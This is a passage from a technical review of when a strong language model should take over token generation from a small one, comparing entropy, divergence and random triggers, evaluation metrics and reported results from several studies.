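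Confident errors seem to matter more in planning. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on travel-planning tasks and measured how many of the user's personal constraints its plans met:

| Strong model | All tokens | Entropy 20% | Confident but contradicted 20% | Combined 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 11.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 32B | 12.8 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

One explanation is that a single confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can spoil a whole plan. However, the differences are only about one percentage point.

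Other groups have had less success with the combined score. In *CROP*, Li, He and Du (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 20 percent of tokens and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests. Accuracy was 23.95 percent when the combined score chose the tokens, 23.72 when entropy chose them, and 23.99 with training on all tokens. The model scored 21.15 before this training, so training added less than 3 points in every case. *TIP* has no comparison with an untrained model or with randomly chosen tokens, so it is hard to tell how impressive it is to nearly match training on all tokens.

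*1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) included random selection, with budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. No method was best in all six settings. Two methods based on KL beat almost all the others for one pair of models at the two smallest budgets, but did about as well as random selection, or worse, for another pair.

### What doesn't carry over to takeovers

A correction can be good training data even when it comes too late to help the answer it appears in, as with the 196. Training may also benefit from tokens where the small model is unsure but agrees with the strong one, although a takeover there is wasted.

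Some disagreements may be useful in one setting but not in the other. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the strong model's preferred tokens were already among the small model's top candidates from cases where they were not. With a budget of about 3 percent, they measured how far training reduced KL(strong‖small) on a fixed set of texts. Choosing high-divergence tokens from the first group reduced it by 0.047, compared with 0.033 for divergence alone, 0.023 for the combined score, 0.021 for random tokens and 0.018 for entropy.

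A small model learns little from a correction that is far outside its own candidates, but the strong model can still write that token in a takeover. The small model may need help most in these places, provided it can continue sensibly afterwards. A trigger that copied Wang and colleagues' rule would skip them.

The budgets also differ. Most of *TIP*'s results use 20 or 50 percent of tokens, whereas R2R's labels suggest that only about 5 percent need a takeover. Divergence was added to the combined score to find confident but contradicted tokens, but Wang and colleagues found that at a 3 percent budget the score picked up fewer of them than random selection did. Xu and colleagues suggest that their scheme could apply to speculative decoding, but they did not test this.

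### A second model's surprise at an answer

Experiments on whole answers test more directly whether a second model can detect errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question by greedy decoding and a second model read the answer in a single pass. They then computed two scores, the second model's perplexity on the answer (the exponential of its average surprise at the tokens) and its average entropy at the same positions.

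The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting the first model's wrong answers. The models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They answered trivia questions from TriviaQA with and without a supporting text.

| Benchmark | Pairs | First model's entropy | Second model's surprise | Second model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with text | 14 | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
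| TriviaQA without text | 15 | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 15 | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, the second model's surprise at the first model's answer beat the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The weakest model, Gemma-270M, was the first model in four of those pairs and did no better than guessing, so its entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Leaving it out changes the means only to 0.75 and 0.63. The second model's entropy was a much weaker signal than its surprise, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the low probability it gave the particular answer, not just from its uncertainty on hard questions.

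TriviaQA with a supporting text gave the opposite result. Surprise beat the first model's entropy in only five of 14 pairs, and Gemma-270M was the first model in four of those. Qwen-7B's surprise at Mistral-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the models had similar gaps in knowledge.

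Wording is another likely cause, because a second model can assign low probability to a correct answer that it would have phrased differently. With Llama-8B and Qwen-7B on TriviaQA, the second model's mean perplexity was 97 even when both models were right. A few extreme cases can dominate such a mean, but a score that measured only correctness should stay low when both models are right. A token-level divergence trigger can also fire when the models only prefer different synonyms.

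The gain on GSM8K was small, at 0.623 against 0.584. One wrong digit with a surprise of 5 nats adds only 0.05 nats to the average surprise over a 100-token answer. The second model also scores each token given the first model's reasoning, so once that reasoning has gone wrong, it may well assign the wrong result a high probability. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the final answers gave a mean AUROC of 0.898, but the second model must then write a complete solution every time.

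A trigger that compares the models at every token avoids the averaging, and it may catch a mistake before any faulty reasoning enters the strong model's context. The weak GSM8K result therefore doesn't rule out a useful token-level signal.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a second model helps detect confident errors. The researchers compared the meaning of answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-form tasks. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers specifically when a model's own samples agreed.

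### Two copies of one model

The second opinion must contain information that the first model's confidence lacks. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether a lower-precision copy of the same model can provide it. Such a copy is made by quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory but changes some answers. Khan and T had 8-bit copies of two small Qwen3 models answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Their error signal was the probability that a lower-precision copy gave to the same answer.

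| Signal | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after shifting the answer options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between a model and its 6-bit copy added almost no information beyond entropy. For the smaller model, the two signals had a rank correlation of 0.83, because small changes to the weights mostly affect answers that were already uncertain. Disagreement didn't help with confident errors either. Among the third of questions where the model was most confident, 29.5 percent of its answers were wrong, and disagreement detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

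Divergence is useful only if the second model is competent. When the second model was a worse, 3-bit copy of the first, Jensen-Shannon divergence had an AUROC of 0.410, so high divergence was a sign that the answer was right. The copy answered almost at random, so it disagreed most with confident answers, which were more often correct.

Shifting the order of the answer options and asking the same model again worked better, with an AUROC of 0.755 among the most confident third. For one wrong answer, the 8-bit copy gave a probability of 0.972 and the 6-bit copy gave 0.961, but after the options were shifted, the probability fell to 0.294. A useful second opinion can therefore come from the same model, as long as something about it differs in a way that exposes the error. Shifting options has no obvious equivalent in the middle of a text.

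### Errors that both models share

Different models often make the same mistakes. One set of questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had four options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. The models agreed substantially more often than that. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a stronger model may make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them.

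*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) collects repeated answers from each model. Among all pairings of answers in which at least one is wrong, it calculates the share where both models give the same wrong answer. Comparing final answers cannot detect these shared errors.

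Shared errors are a bigger problem for detecting errors than for deciding when the strong model should take over. If both models assign high probability to the same wrong token, entropy and KL divergence are both low, so neither triggers a correction. A takeover wouldn't fix the error anyway, because the strong model would write the same token. Shared errors therefore limit how accurate the correction loop can become, whichever trigger it uses.

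### Independence or capability?

Gorbett and Jana argue that, on MMLU, a different second model can be as useful as a more capable one. The difference in accuracy between the two models was almost uncorrelated (0.12) with how well surprise detected errors. On TriviaQA with a supporting text, the correlation was 0.63, so greater capability seemed to help there.

Capability matters more for takeovers than these figures suggest. Suppose a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a system hands over whenever a second model gives a different answer. The table compares two equally accurate stronger models, one that shares many of the small model's errors and one whose errors are more independent.

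| | Stronger model | Equally accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right, second model wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Small model wrong, second model right | 30 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 25 |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Change in right answers after handover | +25 | 0 |

Disagreement detects the small model's errors equally well in both columns, but only the stronger model improves the answers. The more independent model detects more errors but often replaces them with new ones.

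Divergence triggers usually need two models with the same vocabulary, which favours pairs from one family. Such pairs tend to share more errors, but Gorbett and Jana's results don't suggest that this makes the signal worse. Their tables include seven comparisons in which a small Qwen or Llama model is paired with both Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. In all seven, surprise detected errors better when the second model came from the same family as the small one, even in the three cases where that second model was the less accurate of the two. This may be because models from one family use similar wording, so less of the surprise comes from differences in phrasing that have nothing to do with errors. The comparisons involve only two small models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

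## Designing a fair test with random triggers and matched budgets

A random trigger controls for the benefit that strong-model tokens bring regardless of where they are inserted. They could lead the small model to reason more carefully, or just interrupt text that has gone wrong. Shen and colleagues give an example in which the small model, asked about the goals in a football match, repeats the same few lines endlessly, a loop that almost any outside token might have broken.

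### Building the random trigger

A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose several intervention rates, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent, and use a separate set of problems to find the thresholds at which each signal reaches them.
2. For the random trigger, let the strong model take over at each token with a probability equal to the rate. This works without knowing how long the answer will be.
3. Repeat the random runs with several seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of positions.
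4. Run every trigger on the same problems with the same sampling settings, and plot accuracy against the rate that each trigger actually reached.

The share of tokens the strong model writes can be far from the intended share. When Shen and colleagues set thresholds to select the top 3 percent of scores in their calibration text, the strong model wrote about 4 percent of tokens with cross-entropy as the score and about 8 percent with KL(small‖strong). Comparing the two at a nominal 3 percent would let the strong model write about twice as many tokens under KL.

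Two triggers with the same average takeover rate can still differ on individual problems. An entropy trigger may take over more often on hard problems, while a random trigger takes over at the same rate on all of them. The random trigger should make as many takeovers on each problem as the trigger it is compared with, so that the test measures only the choice of positions within an answer. Answer length also matters, because a 4 percent rate is 80 tokens in a 2,000-token answer but 320 in an 8,000-token one.

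Another control separates the effect of where the trigger fires from the effect of which model writes there. Each time the trigger fires, the small model resamples its own token instead of handing over to the strong model. If accuracy rises as much as it does with takeovers, the benefit came from resampling at those positions, not from the strong model.

### Matching position, spacing and token type

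Random takeovers fall evenly across an answer, but divergence is often highest near the start. In Shen and colleagues' data, the 1 percent of tokens with the most disagreement were most common about 5 percent of the way through an answer, and their density was close to uniform by 20 percent. A divergence trigger could therefore beat a random one just by selecting more early tokens, if early tokens matter more.

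Shen and colleagues test this with an early-only control, in which the strong model writes the opening and the small model finishes alone. They set the length of the opening as a share of the strong model's own complete answer. If that answer has 8,000 tokens, a "25 percent" opening has 2,000, which would be two-thirds of the final text if the small model ended it at 3,000 tokens in total. The opening is also one continuous block, long enough for the strong model to set out a whole plan, whereas the trigger hands over one token at a time. The control therefore changes both the position and the clustering of the takeovers.

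A random trigger would match the real one more closely if it reused the token positions at which the real trigger fired on a different problem. Takeovers would still be concentrated early, with the same gaps between them, but most of their connection to the text would be gone. Some connection would remain at the very start, because many answers open with the same words. Shuffling the order of the gaps would keep their lengths but remove the early concentration.

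Spacing could matter because several strong-model tokens in a row can complete a thought that a single token can't. Shen and colleagues' rule makes such runs less likely by requiring each score to stand out from the average of the previous 64, a restriction that a random trigger doesn't have.

The type of token is harder to match. Shen and colleagues sorted tokens into planning words, such as "first", "but" and "wait", and execution tokens, such as digits and operators, and ignored the rest. Planning words made up 1.9 percent of the sorted tokens in the small model's own text but 33.3 percent of those the strong model wrote in takeovers. However, these figures come from different models, and a reasoning model may write "wait" more often everywhere. At the 1 percent of positions with the most disagreement, planning words made up only 14.1 percent of the sorted tokens in the small model's own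 text. A random trigger would provide the missing baseline by measuring the share of planning words that the strong model writes at arbitrary positions.

A type-matched control would then take over at random places where the strong model is about to write a planning word, in the same proportion as the real trigger. If it did equally well, a list of words could replace the divergence score. *Sparse but Critical* gives some reason to doubt that it would, because "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models barely differed at most places where the word occurred.

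### Takeovers and effective changes

A takeover has no effect on the text if the strong model writes the same token the small model would have written. Random takeovers often have no effect, because the models agree at most positions. Suppose their tokens differ at 10 percent of positions. A random trigger with an intervention rate of 25 percent then changes only about 2.5 percent of tokens, while a divergence trigger that fires on 4 percent of tokens could change nearly 4 percent.

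Measurements suggest that 10 percent is reasonable for some tasks. R2R's figure was 10.8 percent overall but 6.8 percent in mathematics. Holsman and colleagues ran standard speculative decoding with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With drafts of 15 tokens, the larger model wrote 8.6 percent of the text on GSM8K and 15.4 percent on CommonsenseQA. These figures are upper limits on how often it replaced a drafted token, because it also adds one token after every draft it accepts in full.

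The 4 percent figure for the divergence trigger is probably too high, because only 50 to 71 percent of takeovers changed the token in the *Sparse but Critical* swaps.

| Trigger | Takeovers | Share that change the token | Effective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, assumed difference rate | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Random, R2R's rate for mathematics | 25% | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Divergence, best case | 4% | 100% | 4% |
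| Divergence, rates from *Sparse but Critical* | 4% | 50–71% | 2.0–2.8% |

Shen and colleagues compare a divergence trigger with a takeover rate of about 4 percent to a random trigger with a rate of 25 percent. The random trigger causes far more takeovers, but if these shares hold for their models, the two triggers change a similar amount of text.

Matching the number of takeovers tests whether a signal makes good use of each one. *Sparse but Critical* matches its random baseline this way, and its count includes takeovers that changed nothing. With DAPO on AIME 2024, the divergence trigger made about 410 takeovers per answer, or 11.9 percent of the text, all at positions above its threshold. The same number of random takeovers would reach only about 49 such positions. A large advantage over this baseline shows that the divergence trigger avoids wasted takeovers, but not that the largest divergences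 are the most important.

A fair test requires the random trigger to change as many tokens as the divergence trigger, choosing only among positions where the two models' tokens differ. If the divergence trigger still gave higher accuracy, the changes it chose would matter more than typical differences between the models.

Under sampling, the count also depends on how the two tokens are drawn. Independent draws can differ even when the models' distributions are identical, as in row (a) of the five-row table. Using the acceptance step from speculative decoding at each takeover avoids this. The final token still follows the strong model's distribution, but the probability that it differs from the small model's draft is as low as possible. That probability equals the total variation between the two distributions, which is 0 in row (a).

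### The recovered-gap score

Researchers often summarise an accuracy curve by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

recovered gap = (accuracy − small) / (strong − small)

Here "small" and "strong" are the accuracies of the two models working alone. The result is 0 if the system is only as accurate as the small model and 1 if it matches the strong one. Averaging it over all budgets from 0 to 100 percent gives a single score. Gorbett and Jana use this score for handing whole questions to the strong model. They describe it as 0 when the questions are chosen at random and 1 when they are chosen perfectly, but their formula gives different values in both cases.

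Suppose a system sends a random share c of the questions to the strong model. Its expected accuracy is

(1 − c) × small + c × strong = small + c × (strong − small)

The recovered gap at that budget is therefore c, and the average of c from 0 to 1 is 0.5.

The paper's tables show the same pattern. On MMLU, Gemma-270M's entropy was almost useless for detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.509, and its recovered-gap scores with four different second models were between 0.497 and 0.506. Across the 13 MMLU pairs with a clear difference in accuracy, entropy averaged 0.546, which is only 0.046 better than chance, though it could be read as more than half the gap. On GSM8K it averaged 0.583. The second model's surprise averaged 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K.

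The highest possible score also varies between pairs. Gemma-270M was right on 5 percent of GSM8K questions and Qwen-7B on 90 percent. A perfect system would have to hand over at least 85 percent of the questions to close that gap, so its average over all budgets could be no higher than about 0.58. Surprise scored 0.507 on this pair, about 9 percent of the way from chance (0.5) to perfect. When two models have similar accuracy but make different mistakes, choosing between them can beat both, and the score can exceed 1. Surprise scored 1.155 with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Averaging raw scores across pairs therefore mixes different scales. Subtracting 0.5 from each score and dividing by that pair's perfect score minus 0.5 would make the scores easier to compare.

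This rescaling doesn't work for pairs of models with almost no gap, because the formula divides by a number close to 0. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B differed by one percentage point on TriviaQA with a supporting text, and the four signals scored between −1.09 and 2.18 for that pair. Gorbett and Jana leave such pairs out of their main averages.

Recovery also depends on which model counts as "strong" in the formula. For their main Qwen3 results, Shen and colleagues divide by the gap between the small model and a reasoning model of the same size, although an 8-billion-parameter model writes the takeover tokens. By this measure, their trigger recovers 91 percent of Pass@8 at a 4 percent intervention rate, but this falls to about 50 percent when measured against the 8-billion-parameter model. For their Llama pair, they measure against the model that writes the tokens, so the 91 percent recovery at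 a 20 percent intervention rate is not comparable to the 91 percent for Qwen3.

The baseline of 0.5 applies only when whole questions are handed to the strong model. When it takes over individual tokens at random, each token affects those after it, so accuracy need not rise in proportion to the share of tokens taken over, and the random curve has to be measured. In Shen and colleagues' tests, random takeovers at 25 percent of tokens recovered about 21 percent of the accuracy gap to the strong model.

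Even when whole questions are assigned at random, accuracy follows a straight line only if it is plotted against the share handed to the stronger model. Holsman and colleagues draw a straight line for random assignment but plot accuracy against tokens per second. On GSM8K, their Llama models generated 31.8 and 8.5 tokens per second. If each generated half of the tokens, the overall speed would be 13.4 tokens per second, not the midpoint of 20.2. The straight line therefore makes random assignment look better than it is and probably understates their method's advantage over it.

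### Detecting errors and improving answers

A signal with a higher AUROC can be worse at improving answers, because AUROC also rises when the signal finds errors that the strong model would repeat. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A strong model gets the same 60 right and fixes 20 of the 40 errors but repeats the other 20. One signal ranks the 20 shared errors first, then the 20 fixable ones, then the correct answers. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but handing over its top 20 questions fixes nothing. Another signal ranks the fixable errors first, then the correct answers, then the shared errors. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, but handing over its top 20 questions fixes all 20 fixable errors. The first signal's recovered-gap score is 0.7, and the second's is 0.9.

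Gorbett and Jana found a milder version of this reversal. When Llama-1B answered TriviaQA questions without a supporting text, its entropy detected errors better than Qwen-7B's surprise, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.738. But surprise was better for deciding which questions to hand to Qwen-7B, with a recovered-gap score of 0.759 against 0.653. One likely reason is that entropy also flags questions neither model can answer, while surprise tends to be higher on questions Qwen-7B would answer differently. Even a trigger with a high AUROC therefore needs to be tested on accuracy after takeovers.

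### Sampling noise

AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one more raises that year's Pass@8 by 3.3 percentage points. Shen and colleagues used 30 problems from each of two years of AIME, 40 from another competition and 100 from each of three larger benchmarks. They weighted the six benchmarks equally in their overall average, so one AIME problem moves it by 0.56 points and one GSM8K problem by 0.17.

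Sampling more answers per problem reduces only part of the noise. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 problems, its average accuracy over eight answers each has a standard error of 3.2 points. With 32 answers each, as in *Sparse but Critical*, that falls to 1.6 points. But if the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, sampling more answers doesn't help. The standard error for predicting its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is 9.1 points, because those 30 problems may have been unusually easy or hard for it.

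Pass@8 on multiple-choice tests also needs a random-guessing baseline. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so eight random guesses include the right answer 90 percent of the time. On 50 of these questions, Shen and colleagues report a Pass@8 of 78 percent for the small model and 88 percent with takeovers. Neither score beats guessing, so average accuracy is the better measure there.

Running two triggers on the same problems removes much of the noise from problem difficulty. The comparison then depends on the problems that only one trigger solves. If, out of 30 AIME problems, one trigger alone solves six and the other alone solves one, the lead is 16.7 points, but two equally good triggers would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Smaller differences take far more problems to detect. If only one of the two triggers solves the problem in 20 percent of cases, it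 takes about 900 problems for a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors.

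## Results when the triggers were run on the same problems

Two research groups have run entropy, divergence and random triggers on the same problems, and they got opposite results on whether entropy or divergence works better. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about divergence, the entropy trigger did best by a wide margin. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, found that divergence beat entropy for all three pairs of models they tried. Both groups found that random triggers did much worse than either.

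### A small model with a much larger helper

Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the small model and Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, as the strong one. The strong model has about 13 times as many parameters. They tested the models on 400 problems from GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions and two years of AIME. For each problem, they sampled eight answers of up to 16,384 tokens each, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

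Before correcting anything, the researchers let the small model answer alone and measured cross-entropy at every token. They summarised how unevenly it was spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With the N scores of an answer sorted from lowest to highest, s(1) to s(N), it is

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) s(i) / (N Σ s(i))

The coefficient is 0 if every token has the same cross-entropy and close to 1 if a single token has all of it. The average over the six benchmarks was 0.936. The coefficient would have the same value if 6.4 percent of tokens shared all the cross-entropy equally and the rest had none.

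A Gini coefficient of 0.936 means that cross-entropy is very concentrated, but the paper gives no coefficient for entropy alone. Entropy is probably concentrated too, because a language model is nearly certain of most tokens. Since cross-entropy includes entropy, some of the 0.936 may reflect the small model's own uncertainty rather than its disagreement with the strong one.

The positions with the highest cross-entropy clustered early and overlapped heavily with the entropy peaks, and the words at those positions were similar for both measures. In the top 1 percent of positions by entropy, 15.8 percent of the tokens classed as planning or execution were planning words, close to the 14.1 percent in the top 1 percent by cross-entropy.

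Cross-entropy predicted wrong answers better than entropy did. Shen and colleagues averaged the 100 highest token scores in each answer, and cross-entropy reached an AUROC of 0.773 on MATH-500 and 0.851 on GSM8K, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for entropy. The accuracies they report for the same predictions are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 answers per benchmark. Each AUROC would then have a standard error of 0.04 or 0.05, so cross-entropy's lead is uncertain. Answer length may also help both scores, because the 100 highest values in a 5,000-token answer tend to be higher than those in a 300-token answer.

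### Accuracy under each trigger

The table below combines results from several tables in the paper, as percentages averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column is the share of the accuracy gap between the small and the strong model that each trigger closed.

| Trigger | Intervention rate | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | 0% | 13.0 | 36.0 | 0% |
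| Random | 10% | 17.7 | 42.0 | 7% |
| Random | 25% | 26.4 | 55.2 | 21% |
| Early-only | 10% | 20.9 | 44.1 | 12% |
| Early-only | 25% | 25.7 | 58.4 | 20% |
| Cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 | 25% |
| Cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 | 61% |
| KL(small‖strong) | 8% | 55.4 | 74.6 | 65% |
| KL(small‖strong) | 17% | 65.4 | 79.8 | 80% |
| Entropy | 8% | 65.8 | 87.2 | 81% |
| Entropy | 20% | 71.3 | 86.4 | 90% |
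| Strong model alone | 100% | 78.1 | 87.3 | 100% |

Random takeovers raised accuracy by roughly half a point for each 1 percent of tokens taken over. Every signal did better than random with fewer takeovers, but the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage because most random takeovers probably left the text unchanged.

Shen and colleagues present the entropy trigger in an appendix, as a substitute that needs less compute and recovers most of the strong model's advantage, but in their results it beat KL. When the strong model took over 8 percent of tokens, entropy beat KL by 10.4 points of accuracy and 12.6 points of Pass@8. Entropy at 8 percent also slightly beat KL at 17 percent. With cross-entropy, they report that Pass@8 reaches 64 percent at a rate of 7 or 8 percent, matching the 0.6-billion-parameter model's own reasoning version. At a rate of about 8 percent, Pass@8 was therefore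 roughly 64 percent with cross-entropy, 75 percent with KL and 87 percent with entropy.

A lead of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if 30 percent of the problems had been solved with one of the two triggers, entropy or KL, but not the other, the standard error of the gap in Pass@8 would be only about 3 points. But the entropy results are averages at two rates for one pair of models, with no breakdown by benchmark, and nobody seems to have repeated them.

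So the signal that predicted failure less well was much better at preventing it. Gorbett and Jana found the same kind of reversal with whole questions.

Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL(small‖strong), yet at a rate of 13 percent it gave lower accuracy than either part did at 8 percent. A sum can rank positions worse than both of its parts, but I would expect it to fall between them.

 That suggests something besides the ranking differed between the runs, such as how the gate treated each score.

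The ranking of cross-entropy and KL also depends on the measure. KL at 8 percent has higher accuracy, while cross-entropy at 13 percent has higher Pass@8. Shen and colleagues suggest that KL finds tokens where the small model is confidently wrong, while cross-entropy makes it more likely that at least one of eight samples succeeds. The unequal rates may be enough to explain the difference. At about 8 percent, KL also leads on Pass@8, and at 17 percent it matches cross-entropy's result at 13 percent. Cross-entropy's 5.4-point lead in Pass@8 also depends on few problems, since 4.4 of those points come from solving eight more of the 60 AIME problems.

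### Other models, another subject, and harm

The other tests used only the cross-entropy trigger. Each pair of numbers in the table is accuracy and Pass@8.

| Models | Problems | Small alone | Strong alone | Rate | With takeovers | Accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | Mathematics | 30.8 / 51.8 | 78.1 / 87.3 | 6% | 43.6 / 73.5 | 27% |
| | | | | 16% | 62.1 / 83.8 | 66% |
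| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 4.6 / 21.2 | 64.8 / 81.4 | 3% | 12.0 / 33.8 | 12% |
| | | | | 12% | 38.0 / 67.9 | 55% |
| | | | | 20% | 55.4 / 76.1 | 84% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 22.5 / 78.0 | 63.2 / 78.0 | 1% | 18.8 / 82.0 | −9% |
| | | | | 3% | 26.1 / 78.0 | 9% |
| | | | | 5% | 37.1 / 88.0 | 36% |

Takeovers at 12 percent of tokens closed about as much of the gap for the Llama pair as takeovers at 13 percent did for the smallest Qwen model. At 3 or 4 percent, they closed only half as much. Because the two Llama models are the same size, this pair can test whether sparse corrections work but not whether they save computation.

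On GPQA-Diamond, the small model alone was no more accurate than guessing. The drop at a rate of 1 percent could be noise, since there were only 50 questions. The gain at 5 percent looks real, but GPQA-Diamond is the only test outside mathematics.

Takeovers rarely stopped the small model from solving a problem it could already solve. With the cross-entropy trigger at 13 percent, 152 of the 400 problems went from no right answers in eight attempts to at least one, and only three went the other way. This count excludes milder harm, such as a problem falling from seven right answers to one. Some milder harm did occur with takeovers at 6 percent of tokens, when the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.4 to 72.0 percent even though its Pass@8 rose from 93 to 97.

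Huang and colleagues saw something similar on a few AIME problems, where a small number of takeovers lowered accuracy but a larger number raised it. When they read the answers, some of the inserted tokens seemed unfamiliar to the base model, which then failed to continue coherently.

### The opposite order in pairs of equal size

Huang and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model with 14 or 32 billion parameters and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. They generated 32 answers to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and varied each signal's threshold to measure accuracy at different intervention rates. With every signal, the base model reached the trained version's accuracy at intervention rates between 5 and 30 percent. Divergence, measured as the average of the two directions of KL, required fewer interventions than entropy. For one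 pair, they also tested each direction separately, and both still required fewer interventions than entropy. They report these comparisons as curves, so the exact differences are hard to determine.

A fourth signal did best. It looks at the token v that the base model has just drawn and computes

log q(v) − log p(v)

The trained version takes over when this difference falls below a threshold. With a threshold of −0.5, it takes over when it gives the token less than 61 percent of the probability the base model gave it. In one pair of models, takeovers at 8.8 percent of tokens brought accuracy to 52.0 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for the trained version alone.

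KL(small‖strong) is the average of this difference, with its sign reversed, over all possible draws. KL scores the position before a token is drawn, while the new signal scores the token that was drawn. In row (c) of the five-row table, a KL trigger fires whichever token the small model draws. The log-probability difference is −3.0 if the model draws token 1, which is wrong, but +1.2 if it draws token 2, which is right, so the new signal does not fire on the good draw. It still fires on synonyms, as in row (e), where drawing token 1 gives −2.4.

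Reinforcement learning may have changed these models at positions where the base model was confident, which an entropy trigger would miss. *Sparse but Critical* examined the base model's entropy at positions with a Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.1. With SimpleRL, the base model was uncertain at most of these positions, but with DAPO it was confident at many of them. DAPO limits less tightly how far a training step can raise a token's probability, and loosening that limit in a 7-billion-parameter model also increased the share of confident positions. One of Huang and colleagues' three pairs used DAPO. None used SimpleRL, for which entropy might have done about as well as divergence.

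Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how well entropy finds such positions for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its trained version. Entropy identified the 10 percent of tokens with the highest KL with an AUROC of about 0.95, but a classifier that combined entropy with five other features still had to flag 15 to 17 percent of all tokens to catch 90 percent of them. No single feature of the base model identified the tokens with the lowest log q(v) − log p(v) with an AUROC above 0.63. Entropy is therefore a poor substitute for the signal that worked best for Huang and colleagues. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) likewise found that selecting high-entropy tokens misses many positions of high Jensen-Shannon divergence that an index based on surprise catches.

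### Choosing the place and choosing the token

A trigger determines only where the strong model writes. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of where it writes from the effect of which token it writes, using 120 AIME problems and 16 answers to each. Their trigger had no threshold, and the trained version of the base model took over wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens.

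| Condition | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, writing its own top token wherever the top tokens differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Takeovers by the trained version wherever the top tokens differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained version alone | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Every answer with takeovers began with "Alright", the trained version's usual first word, and that word alone accounted for about a third of the total gain. Making the base model use its own most probable token at the chosen places added 1.5 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Using the trained version's tokens there instead added another 3.7 points.

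Planning words don't explain the gain either. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words and about 2 percent were to opening and pause words.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting the trained model take over wherever the two models' top tokens differ recovers its accuracy exactly, while replacing 1.0 to 4.1 percent of tokens. The paper used greedy decoding, which guarantees this result. Each model always writes its top token, so the combined answer is identical to the one the trained model would write alone.

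With a threshold of 1.2, the paper's entropy trigger matched the trained model on MATH-500 for one pair of models, came close for a second and improved on the base model for the other two, using 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens. Entropy was a good substitute for the trained model on this benchmark but did not outperform it. The paper's random control inserted random tokens at the chosen positions, so it doesn't show how well choosing positions at random would have worked.

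### What could explain entropy's lead

Unlike a KL trigger, an entropy trigger wastes some takeovers where the two models agree. If the entropy trigger still performs better at the same takeover rate, the KL trigger must have another disadvantage that outweighs this benefit.

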